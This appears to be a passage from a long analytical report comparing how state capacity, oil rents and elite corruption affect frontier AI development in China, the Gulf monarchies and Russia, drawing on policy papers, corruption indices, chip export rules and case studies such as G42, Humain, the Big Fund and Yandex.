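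Government data may also be harder to use in other sectors. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) cites the same research but notes that institutional and technical obstacles there kept officials and companies from sharing data efficiently. The firms that led Chinese facial recognition, such as SenseTime and Megvii, do not now lead in language models, which suggests that police data was not a decisive advantage for AI in general.

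### Smart authoritarianism and the state's many roles

The political scientist Jennifer Lind makes the broadest case that the Chinese government helped innovation. Many scholars had expected autocracy to hold China back, because censorship and control over universities and companies help keep a ruler safe but also deprive inventors of information and freedom. Dartmouth's *Smart Authoritarianism* (2025) presents her book *Autocracy 2.0* (2025) as an explanation of how China defied that expectation. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, describes smart authoritarianism as a strategy of keeping political dominance while limiting the economic damage from repression.

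Lind attributes China's success to its rulers, who adapted their methods of control so that the country could compete. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary, she concludes that countries which copy them will be more competitive than many observers expect. This kind of restraint needs a capable state. Officials who can identify and watch a few dangerous critics can let scientists travel and companies experiment, whereas a government with poor information has to repress people more widely.

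In *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, Bequelin (2026) questions whether draconian control and economic growth can coexist without contradiction, and points to the generally poor economic record of dictatorships. The theory of smart authoritarianism also risks explaining too much. If we call a government "smart" because its companies innovate, every success will confirm the theory, and we will dismiss any failure as the work of a less smart autocracy. A fair test would classify governments by how they treat scientists and companies, and would do so before anyone knows the results. Singapore would surely count as smart by that standard, but it has no frontier model, so smart authoritarianism is at most one of several requirements for building one.

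According to the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, the Chinese government makes policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them, buys from them and regulates them (University of Cologne, *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*). The government combines strict control of information with rules that favour industry. Zhang (2024) argues that China's AI laws give the public very little protection but signal to companies that the government wants them to grow. She expects this leniency to give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones, at the risk of accidents that regulators are too slow to prevent.

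Zhang's account fits the evidence on data and funding better than central command does. However, the government's roles require different amounts of state capacity. Any government can be lenient, and some are lenient only because they have no inspectors, but supplying usable data or buying software that works takes competent officials. The roles can also conflict, since a government that owns part of an AI company and depends on its products has reasons not to regulate it strictly.

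### AI Plus

More recent policy focuses on getting people to use AI. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of the Chinese Platform State*, see cheap, large-scale deployment as China's potential advantage in the global competition. The government's main programme for this is AI Plus, which the premier announced in March 2024 and the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in detail in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets for AI agents and smart devices are more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

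AI Plus can't explain how Chinese labs got near the frontier, because the detailed plan came seven months after DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous worldwide. It may help them stay there by bringing in customers, whose payments and feedback improve later models. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven CAISI tests, which suggests that price is a strength.

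The programme's success will be hard to judge. "Penetration" could mean that people rely on an AI system every day or that a factory has installed one but does not use it. Local officials have the same reasons to exaggerate adoption as they had to build unnecessary data centres. Microsoft's estimate of AI use in China is too unreliable to help.

### Built, enabled or not prevented

The Chinese state tried to build large AI models, but private companies built the country's frontier models. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the national and city governments supported, released Wu Dao 2.0. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, but private companies overtook the academy. The project still gave some researchers valuable experience. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led it, also co-founded Z.ai.

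China's large, educated population and huge home market might explain its AI progress apart from the government's competence, but these advantages depend partly on the state. Population alone isn't enough, since India has more people and no frontier model. Education and income are better explanations, but the state ran the schools and universities and built many of the roads and power stations behind China's growth. The government's internet controls also block leading American chatbots, and American companies don't offer them in mainland China, so local firms face less competition for more than a billion customers.

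This overlap makes it impossible to say how much of China's success would remain if a less capable government had ruled the same population. Researchers will credit the state with a great deal if they count education as its work, and with little if they treat education as a separate cause. Crediting the state seems closer to the truth for universities and electricity, because officials had to plan, fund and run them for decades. It is much less convincing for market size, because China would have a large market under almost any government that allowed growth.

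It also mattered that the Chinese state mostly left these companies alone, because it could have stopped any of them and sometimes did get in their way. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company. The training kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips and released the model late. Hymans's theory of nuclear programmes predicts this kind of harm when politicians choose engineers' tools. DeepSeek's engineers reversed the choice within months, which Iraqi nuclear scientists generally could not do.

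"Enabled" is therefore the best description, mainly because of universities and infrastructure that predate any AI strategy. Direct help came later and was less consistent: city funds supported Z.ai but not DeepSeek's rise, police data helped a different branch of AI, and much of the subsidised computing capacity went unused. A country's record in higher education and electricity is thus probably a better predictor than its AI plan. Luck may also matter, since nobody could have predicted from measures of the Chinese bureaucracy in 2021 that a hedge fund in Hangzhou was about to buy 10,000 chips.

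## Rent dependence and the case of the Gulf states

The Gulf's oil monarchies can spend hundreds of times more on AI than the roughly $150 million that DeepSeek's first big chip cluster cost, and hardly anyone at home can stop them. They are therefore the best test of whether money can replace a capable state, and whether getting that money from oil also damages the state.

In economics, a rent is income above the cost of producing something. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to extract and sells for $70, the rent is $60. Governments collect it through state oil companies, royalties and taxes on producers. Rent dependence is the share of a state's revenue or economy that comes from rent.

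### Measuring dependence

The World Bank estimates resource rents by subtracting extraction costs from the value of output at world prices, then expresses them as a share of GDP. Budgets show the share of government revenue that comes from oil and gas. The table gives rounded figures for both shares, next to each country's Hanson-Sigman rank for state capacity.

| Country | Resource rents as a share of GDP, 2021 | Oil and gas as a share of government revenue, 2025 | Capacity rank, 2010 |
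|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | about 28% | about 78% (planned) | 29 |
| Saudi Arabia | about 25% | about 55% | 94 |
| Russia | about 18% | about 23% (federal) | 52 |
| UAE | about 17% | roughly half | 37 |

The UAE's budget figure is the least certain, because much of Abu Dhabi's oil income goes to its state oil company and investment funds without passing through a published budget. Russia also scores differently on the two measures, because its economy depends on resources about as much as the UAE's does, but its government collects far more from ordinary taxes. The budget measure suits the argument better, since the harm that theorists attribute to rents works mainly through taxation.

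Both measures share a flaw. If $R$ is a country's rents and $N$ is the rest of its income, dependence is

$$d = \frac{R}{R+N}$$

Suppose two countries each earn $50 billion in rents, and one has $50 billion of other income while the other has $150 billion. The first depends on rents for 50% of its income and the second for 25%, although their oil is equally valuable. The second country may have more industry because it has a better government. High dependence would then correlate with bad government even if oil did no harm. Some researchers use rents per person to avoid this problem, and by that measure Qatar and the UAE are far richer in oil and gas than Russia.

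### How rents might weaken a state

Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani set out the standard account in *The Rentier State* (1987). Luciani distinguished states that tax production at home from states that distribute income from abroad. He put a state in the second group if more than 40% of its revenue came from abroad. All three Gulf monarchies in the table exceed that threshold, but Russia does not.

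To tax incomes, a government needs records of who lives where, what they earn and which companies pay them, as well as inspectors who can read accounts. Oil leaves the country through a few terminals, so a small office can collect the revenue without those records. A government that relies on oil revenue may therefore never create them, and it will then lack them when it wants to regulate companies.

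Oil money also lets a ruler win support by handing out government jobs, and in Qatar and the UAE most working citizens are on the public payroll. People given jobs as their share of the national wealth have little reason to do them well. Because citizens pay little tax, they have less standing to demand audits, parliaments and courts in return. The political scientist Michael Ross called this the taxation effect in a 2001 article, and added that oil pays for patronage and police.

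None of these steps is inevitable. Gulf governments don't tax wages, but they keep detailed registers of residents because they distribute benefits and police migrant workers. Saudi Arabia also introduced a value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it to 15% in 2020, and the UAE began taxing company profits at 9% in 2023. These reforms followed a slump in oil prices, as the theory predicts, but they suggest that a rich rentier state can build some of the capacity it lacks within a few years.

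### The evidence on oil and government

Most research on rent dependence concerns democracy rather than the quality of officials. Ross's (2013) literature review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable, increases some types of corruption and, under certain conditions, makes violent conflict more likely in low- and middle-income countries. Ross does not list a general loss of administrative skill among these harms.

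Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed even the link with autocracy. Earlier studies mostly compared countries with one another, so what looked like an effect of Saudi Arabia's oil could have come from some other lasting feature of the country. Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time and found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with a loss of democracy. The published version (2011) adds that a country's reliance on resources depends partly on its other features.

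Andersen and Ross (2012) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the long historical record mixes two eras. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the oil, and Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth did hinder transitions to democracy from that point on. The distinction is fair, since the theory concerns money that reaches rulers.

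Even if Ross is right about durability, the consequence for AI is unclear. Charron and Lapuente argued that monarchs invest in administration when they expect to stay in power for a long time. If oil keeps a royal family secure, it could therefore improve the civil service. Population size probably matters too, since oil states in the Middle East and North Africa with many people to support tend to have weaker rule of law than the small Gulf monarchies.

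### Well-run companies in oil states

In *Defying the resource curse*, Hertog (2010) asked how several Gulf monarchies came to own highly profitable, well-managed state companies when rentier theory predicts waste. A leading example is SABIC, the Saudi petrochemicals producer founded in 1976. Hertog attributes these pockets of efficiency to two conditions.

Two conditions helped the Gulf states run state companies commercially. The first is that they never had a populist movement that mobilised the masses. Populist governments in Algeria and Libya used state companies to create jobs and correct injustices, which made the companies hard to run for profit. The second is that Gulf rulers could set economic policy without much interference. A king could appoint a few able managers, keep the ministries away from them and let them run the firm as a business. An article in Good Authority makes a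 similar point about state companies in general: the efficient ones are usually structured like private companies, and the inefficient ones work like government departments.

However, profit is a doubtful measure of good management in an oil state, because a boom can make a mediocre state company look well run. *Thresholds in natural resource rents and state owned enterprise profitability* (2021) used data on 91,094 firms in 101 countries. It found that state companies were less productive than private ones, but became more profitable once resource rents rose about 139% to 192% above their long-term median.

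If Hertog is right, a national capacity score will be a poor guide to a Gulf state's AI, because the ruler can set up a good organisation within an ordinary administration. Kuwait is a rough test of this, because it is rich in oil but its elected parliament obstructed many government projects until the emir suspended it in 2024. It has no AI company comparable to those of its neighbours.

### What Abu Dhabi built

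Abu Dhabi, the emirate with most of the UAE's oil, has set up several AI organisations. The largest company is G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so few officials could block its plans. MGX, which G42 and the state fund Mubadala founded in 2024, invests in AI companies and infrastructure abroad. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, makes the Falcon models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) trains researchers and also builds models.

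Outsiders can't easily tell whether G42 is efficient. Toukan (2025), in *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, notes that the political economy of many Gulf AI investments is still opaque. Published models are easier to judge, and a simple rule estimates the computing effort behind them:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a piece of text), and $D$ is the number of training tokens.

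| Model | Developer | Released | $N$ | $D$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon-H1 34B | Technology Innovation Institute | 2025 | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-V2 | MBZUAI | 2025 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |

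The institute's training compute barely changed between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the largest American training runs grew from about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to about 5 × 10²⁶ over the same period. Abu Dhabi had the money to keep up but did not, perhaps because it couldn't get the chips or because it preferred small models that are cheap to run.

DeepSeek V3 came close to the best models of its day, while the UAE's Falcon 180B did not, despite using slightly more computation in training. A year of published progress explains some of the difference, but Falcon-H1 came out five months after DeepSeek V3 and still competed with a lower class of model. The comparison also leaves out the computation used in experiments before the final training runs. Even so, the gap suggests that the UAE was short of experienced people as well as chips.

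The UAE can afford to hire AI researchers but may not be able to keep them. Several of Falcon's main researchers left in 2023 to found a company, Adaptive ML. The long-term answer is to train researchers at MBZUAI, but the university admitted its first students only in 2021, and China's experience suggests that universities take decades to produce results. MBZUAI's best-known early model, K2 Think, was adapted from an open-weight Alibaba model, so it doesn't show that the UAE can build its own, but the university trained K2-V2 from scratch. The UAE can therefore build respectable models, but none near the frontier.

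### Capacity announced and capacity running

The UAE has made its largest commitment to data centres. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with G42 leading a consortium of American partners (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that costs about $30 billion.

| Project | Announced | Position in late 2026 |
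|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, including Stargate UAE | 5 GW | Buildings for 200 MW finished, not yet in service |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 3 GW by 2030 | Raising money and building |
| All Saudi data centres | – | 467 MW in early 2026 |

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported the completion of the first two buildings on 8 December 2026. They make up 4% of the planned campus. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that they are now entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before customers use it. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promised 500 megawatts in 2026.

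Zanon (2026) points out in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus, at full size, could use power equal to a quarter of current Emirati demand. The UAE has managed a project on that scale before. A South Korean consortium built the Barakah nuclear power station, whose four reactors now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. A state seems to get much more for its money when it is a competent customer. Libya also bought nuclear equipment but left much of it in packing crates, whereas the Emirati government could write a workable contract, set up a nuclear regulator and keep the plant running, though it hired many foreigners to do so, including the regulator's first head.

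### Saudi Arabia and the limits of oil money

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, a state fund worth about $900 billion, launched the AI company Humain in May 2025. Humain then turned to outside investors as the kingdom reined in spending, according to Hancock (2026) in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*. It aims to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029 and is also seeking $2.5 billion for a data centre fund. An adviser told Hancock that the Public Investment Fund had been explicit that its companies must draw less on the state.

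So far, much of Humain's new money has come from other parts of the state, so oil rents still fund the company indirectly. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reports that the state oil company paid in cash during 2026 and also contributed AI and digital assets. The Public Investment Fund kept 51%. In November Humain agreed to borrow $667 million from the National Infrastructure Fund, another state body, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

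These sums are small compared with the cost of the plan. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, Humain's 3 gigawatts would cost about $90 billion, and Aramco's $2.6 billion would pay for less than 90 megawatts. Total Saudi data centre capacity grew from 68 megawatts in 2021 to 467 in early 2026, roughly 90 megawatts a year. Humain alone would have to add more than 600 megawatts a year to reach its target.

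Rent dependence makes AI funding unreliable even when officials are competent. Oil income rises and falls with the world price, while chips need replacing every few years. A state that finances AI from rents may have to cut back just when its rivals are spending more.

### Chips with an expiry date

Gulf states can't buy the best chips without American permission. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) describes what G42 has conceded to get that permission. In 2024 the company removed its Huawei equipment and gave Microsoft a board seat as part of Microsoft's investment. The US government still favoured American companies at first. Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* notes that earlier approvals for projects in the UAE went to firms such as Microsoft and Oracle. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported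 G42's argument that it could safely own chips as well as house them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared G42 to buy 35,000 chips, and Humain received a similar allowance.

In return, G42 is building a system that shows American officials in real time what its chips are doing. The UAE Embassy describes cryptographic tracking of every workload. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes the State Department as making continued access conditional on "demonstrable security compliance".

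In July 2026 the US government relaxed its rules on advanced chips for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who may now receive them there.

| Buyer | Terms |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No licence needed; state-owned companies and contractors excluded |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle | No licence needed |
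| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed, but officials intend to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | Licence needed unless officials approve them |

To keep their status after April, G42 and Core42 must become American companies or win new approval. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American firms. Such a sale would secure the chips, but American firms would then own most of the company that was supposed to give the UAE its own AI.

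Saudi Arabia doesn't have the UAE's new status, but an analyst told Hancock that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar deal. Neither country can treat its access as permanent. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and warned that countries that tolerate evasion could lose their status (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

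### Hosts and targets

American companies will use most of the Abu Dhabi campus. A preliminary agreement in 2025 allowed for 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth for G42. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, which G42 is building. Humain's expansion looks similar on a smaller scale, with 50 of its 84 megawatts for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). Hosting brings income, jobs and experience, but the operator decides what runs on the machines.

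The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, showed that data centres in the Gulf are also exposed to military attack. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, draws on six people familiar with the plan. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region had not fully recovered by September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that hosts American troops, as a possible target.

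The UAE had planned a single campus of 10 square miles, but it now seems likely to build the later phases at several sites around the country. Officials are also considering underground halls, air defences and mountain locations for military data. The first phase is going ahead with some added protection. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval, and G42 said work was progressing as planned. If the Reuters account is right, officials noticed a serious weakness and started to correct it within months, as a capable administration should. But the partnership that brought the chips also gave Iran a reason to target them, and spreading out the sites will probably make them more expensive.

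### Influence

Gulf investors have also bought stakes in foreign AI developers. MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and the UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States. A minority shareholder can't make a developer withdraw a model or hand over its weights, so these stakes don't amount to building or regulating AI. They may still have helped the UAE get chips. Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026) reports that the UAE is the only country in its new export group outside the multilateral control regimes. In announcing the UAE's move to that group, the Commerce Department cited both Emirati investment and the UAE's help in the war with Iran.

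Some American politicians suspect that the UAE also gained influence through a private investment. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report, says that entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025. It lists ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including the chip approvals. The order of events doesn't establish that the purchase caused those decisions. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected the suggestion and said that the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway. TNW notes that no one has made a finding of improper conduct.

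The United States seems to have more influence over the UAE than the UAE has over it. American officials have persuaded G42 to break with China's AI industry and have gained visibility into its data centres, and they may soon obtain American ownership of the company. Oil money has made the UAE a strong user and host of AI and a modest builder, but the country still depends on the United States.

### AI income as a new kind of rent

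AI could also produce rents. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that if AI comes to do most of the valuable work, states and companies will earn income without needing many people. They would then have less reason to educate citizens, keep them healthy or share power with them, much as an oil state can neglect people whose taxes it doesn't need.

One objection is that AI is a poor substitute for oil as a source of state income. Oil keeps its value in the ground for decades, whereas chips wear out and new models overtake old ones within months. A ruler who relied on income from AI would still depend on engineers and foreign suppliers, as G42's licence shows. Drago and Laine could answer that sufficiently advanced AI would replace the engineers too, but the ruler would still need chips. Much of the income from AI also currently goes to American companies.

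The evidence from the Gulf is mixed. For half a century its rulers have needed little tax or labour from their citizens, yet they pay for schools, hospitals and universities. But they have few citizens to provide for, and the benefits depend on the oil price and the rulers' goodwill. The migrant workers who do most of the work in Qatar and the UAE receive much less.

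## Elite corruption and the case of Russia

Russia has no AI model near the frontier, although its budget depends less on oil and gas than those of the Gulf monarchies and its universities have trained excellent mathematicians and programmers for generations. Elite corruption, the use of high office for private gain, is an obvious possible explanation. The kind of corruption may matter as much as the amount, since China's chip industry was making real progress when investigators found serious corruption among its leaders.

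### Theft, bribes and paid access

Elite corruption differs from petty bribery, in which a policeman or clerk takes a small payment. It also differs from low state capacity. An honest ministry can waste an AI budget because nobody there understands the technology, while a corrupt but well-organised ministry can steal the budget efficiently. One test is whether a project would have worked if everyone involved had been honest. Gaddafi's nuclear equipment would probably have stayed in its crates even if everyone had been honest, which suggests a lack of capacity. The two problems also worsen each other, since a minister who sells posts ends up with officials who can't do the work.

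Yuen Yuen Ang's *The Unbundled Corruption Index (UCI)* (2025) sorts corruption by who takes part and whether it involves theft or an exchange.

| | Theft | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary officials | Petty theft: stealing public money or extorting it from citizens | Speed money: small bribes to get past an obstacle or a delay |
| Elites | Grand theft: embezzling large sums from the state | Access money: large rewards to powerful officials for exclusive privileges |

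Ang argues that access money can coexist with rapid growth. A developer who pays a governor for cheap land still has to build something to profit from it, and the governor can collect more if the developer prospers. An official who embezzles the land budget gains nothing from growth. Ang compares theft to toxic drugs, speed money to painkillers and access money to steroids, because access money stimulates investment but has serious side effects. It steers money towards people with connections, widens inequality and builds up financial risks that may stay hidden until a crisis.

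In 2017 and 2018 she asked experts on 15 countries how common particular corrupt practices were, and turned the answers into scores from 0 to 10. China and Russia scored almost the same on access money. Russia scored higher than China on grand theft (7.2 against 6.1) and on speed money (8.6 against 6.6). This fits her view that Russian corruption does more economic damage than Chinese corruption.

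The evidence is thin, because some countries had only four experts, and a one-point gap between two countries could easily come from which experts answered. As with ratings of bureaucracies, knowledge of China's faster growth may also have influenced the experts' answers. Andrew Wedeman, another scholar of Chinese corruption, thinks China's corruption resembled many of the most destructive cases elsewhere.

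Even if Ang is right about growth in general, access money may do more harm in frontier AI than in property development. It matters little which firm bribes the governor for the right to build an apartment block, because many firms can build one. But only a few teams in any country can train a leading model, and a government that gives its scarce chips to a well-connected firm may leave the best team without any.

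### Scores for four autocracies

Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026) rates the public sectors of 182 countries from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean). It combines 13 sources that collect the views of experts and businesspeople. V-Dem's corruption measure, which Our World in Data's *Political Corruption Index* (2026) republishes, covers the executive, the wider public sector, the legislature and the courts. It runs from 0 (less corrupt) to 1 (more corrupt). Transparency International uses V-Dem as a source and converts its scores to the 0–100 scale. The table gives the converted scores from the *CPI 2025 Ranking Table*.

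| Country | Transparency International score | World rank | Standard error | V-Dem, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 69 | 21 | 2.3 | 68 |
| Saudi Arabia | 57 | 45 | 3.8 | 53 |
| China | 43 | 76 | 1.3 | 37 |
| Russia | 22 | 157 | 1.5 | 21 |

The V-Dem figures come from its 2025 release, and V-Dem has since published data covering 2025. Both measures rank the four countries in the same order, but that order does not match their ability to build AI. China, the only one of the four near the frontier, ranks third. The UAE scores higher than the United States, which scores 64.

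Surveys of business executives also raise the Gulf scores considerably. Two such surveys gave the UAE 87 and 78, and Saudi Arabia 77 and 67. Without them, the UAE's average would fall to about 64 and Saudi Arabia's to 52. Executives in an autocracy depend on the government's goodwill and may answer cautiously. In an extreme case, one executive survey gave Azerbaijan 84 while six other sources rated it between 14 and 32, which raised its overall score from about 21 to 30. Much of Azerbaijan's rise could be an artefact of that survey, though Transparency International Russia's *CPI 2025* treats it as an improvement that makes Russia look worse by comparison.

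A single score also can't show which type of corruption dominates. The index doesn't cover money laundering either, and Transparency International considers the UAE vulnerable to it despite the country's high score. In a monarchy, even private gain can be hard to define. Sheikh Tahnoon is both a senior member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family and the chairman of G42, so he can benefit from the company's success without anyone paying a bribe.

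Good corruption scores in autocracies may not last either. Transparency International warns that anti-corruption efforts in these countries usually come from the top and can end suddenly if the ruler's interests change. A ten-year AI programme would need the ruler to keep supporting those efforts throughout.

### Three ways to damage an AI programme

The simplest harm is stolen money, but steady skimming may cost less progress than one might expect. Suppose officials steal a share $s$ of a budget for chips, and the training compute of frontier models grows by a factor of $g$ each year. A programme that was keeping up with the frontier would then fall behind by

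$$t = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)}{\ln g}$$

years. Epoch AI's estimates for the largest American training runs imply that compute grew about fivefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, stealing 30% of the budget costs less than three months, and stealing half costs about five. The formula assumes that the remaining money still buys good chips and that competent people use them. Theft does far more damage when it determines what the state buys, because a dishonest official may prefer a grand building with padded costs to a modest project that would work.

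Rulers can also put loyal people in technical posts. In 2020 Moscow State University chose Katerina Tikhonova, whom Reuters has identified as Vladimir Putin's daughter, to run its new AI institute. She has an advanced degree in physics and mathematics, so the appointment doesn't prove incompetence. But few colleagues would feel free to tell her that a project was failing, and similar silence hid the delays in Iraq's nuclear programme.

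The third danger is that founders who expect powerful people to take their companies will leave the country. Pavel Durov, who founded the Russian social network VKontakte, lost control of it in 2014. He left Russia after refusing to give the security services data on Ukrainian protesters, and built the messaging service Telegram abroad. In December 2021, companies linked to the state gas company Gazprom and to Yury Kovalchuk, a banker close to Putin, took control of VKontakte's parent company. The new chief executive was Vladimir Kiriyenko, the son of a senior Kremlin official. Other founders could see that they might lose a successful company too, and some would have had reason to keep their next one small or abroad.

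### China's chip fund

In 2014 China set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, to develop a domestic chip industry. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round and 204 billion in its second. In July 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency opened investigations into Ding Wenwu, who ran the fund, and Lu Jun, the former head of the company that managed its money. The authorities also detained Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup. In May 2025 a court found that Zhao had embezzled state assets worth about 470 million yuan and had caused further losses of about 890 million. It gave him a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which Chinese courts usually commute to life in prison.

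Meanwhile, companies in the same network were making technical progress. Yangtze Memory, a memory-chip maker that Zhao had chaired, was selling chips with 232 layers of storage cells by late 2022, about as early as any foreign rival. In 2023 SMIC, another company the Big Fund had backed, made an advanced processor for a Huawei phone despite American controls on chipmaking equipment. In 2024 the government raised 344 billion yuan for a third round, slightly more than the first two rounds combined.

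Serious elite corruption can therefore exist alongside technical success. But Zhao's main crime was embezzlement, which should be the most harmful type of corruption according to Ang's theory, so the case doesn't fit well with her claim that Chinese elites mostly sell access. Technical success may have been possible anyway because the proven theft was small for an industry of this size. Zhao embezzled 470 million yuan, about 0.3% of the Big Fund's first round. But courts only count what investigators find and choose to prosecute, so the true losses may have been much larger.

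Wuhan Hongxin, founded in 2017, was one of several projects that achieved nothing. It promised a chip factory costing about 128 billion yuan, and a district government backed it even though its founders had little experience of making chips. The money ran out, construction stopped in 2020, and the factory never went into production. China could afford such a failure because it was paying for many other projects, whereas a smaller country might have had only one.

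The investigations also suggest some state capacity, since the party investigated and replaced the heads of a strategic fund without abandoning the programme, though it took eight years to act. Leaders may have been punishing officials as much for disappointing results as for theft. The scandals had little direct bearing on who trained China's best models, because the fund supports chips and DeepSeek's early money came from a private hedge fund.

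### Skolkovo and Rosnano

Russia has also tried to build a high-technology industry with state money. In 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev launched Skolkovo, a technology park outside Moscow whose companies received tax breaks and grants. Three years later investigators accused one of its senior managers of improperly paying about $750,000 to Ilya Ponomarev, a member of parliament, for lectures and research. Ponomarev had supported the mass protests against Putin, so the case may have been partly meant to punish him. Counting scandals is therefore a poor way to measure corruption in a personalist regime, where prosecutions may depend mainly on who has lost the ruler's favour.

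Skolkovo's best achievement was probably Skoltech, a graduate university that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped to set up in 2011. It trained researchers in AI among other subjects. MIT ended the partnership the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so Skoltech lost its most important foreign partner because of the war rather than corruption.

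Rosnano, a state nanotechnology company, began in 2007 with 130 billion roubles of public money. Its most famous investment was Plastic Logic, a British company that made flexible electronic screens. Anatoly Chubais, Rosnano's head, showed Putin a prototype tablet for Russian schools in 2011 and planned a factory near Moscow, but it never opened. In late 2021 Rosnano warned that it might not be able to repay its debts. Chubais left Russia soon after the invasion of Ukraine, and investigators later opened criminal cases over the Plastic Logic deal.

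It is hard to tell how much of this failure came from theft. Honest investors in new technology often lose money, and many did on flexible screens. But a private fund that kept losing money would have had trouble raising more, whereas Rosnano survived for 14 years on state capital and guarantees. That points to weak oversight, which could have allowed both theft and bad investments to continue.

### Yandex loses its founder

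Yandex was the Russian company most likely to develop advanced AI. It ran the country's leading search engine, which had withstood competition from Google, and it had the engineers, data and computers to train large models. The state had been increasing its control over the company for years. In 2009 Yandex gave the state bank Sberbank a special share with a veto over large sales of its stock, and in 2019, under pressure from parliament, it gave a new foundation the power to block some deals.

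The war then broke the company up. Trading in its shares stopped in New York in February 2022, and the European Union imposed sanctions on its co-founder Arkady Volozh that June. He resigned as chief executive and later condemned the invasion. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business to Russian managers and investors, including a fund linked to the oil company Lukoil. They paid 475 billion roubles (about $5.2 billion), roughly a quarter of the company's market value at the end of 2021. Russian rules required sellers from "unfriendly" countries to accept a discount of at least half.

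Such a rule transfers wealth from foreign owners to whichever buyers the government approves. No public evidence settles why the government approved these buyers, so it is unclear whether the transfers are elite corruption. But a Russian founder who saw them happen would reasonably conclude that ownership depends on the Kremlin's consent.

Volozh and about 1,300 employees kept the parts of the business outside Russia and renamed them Nebius. In September 2025 Nebius signed a contract to supply Microsoft with computing capacity worth at least $17.4 billion, more than three times the price of the Russian business. Russia evidently lost people who could build large AI data centres. But Nebius also needed Nvidia chips, foreign capital and an American customer, none of which Volozh could have had in Moscow after 2022 even under an honest government.

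### GigaChat and YandexGPT

Sber, as Sberbank now calls itself, is majority state-owned and very profitable. It drafted Russia's first national AI strategy in 2019 and released its language model GigaChat in 2023. The bank resembles the well-run state companies that Hertog found in the Gulf, and it shows that a very corrupt country can still have an organisation able to train large models. In November 2025 Sber published the weights of a version with 702 billion parameters, about 36 billion of which are used for each token. Its design closely follows DeepSeek V3, released 11 months earlier.

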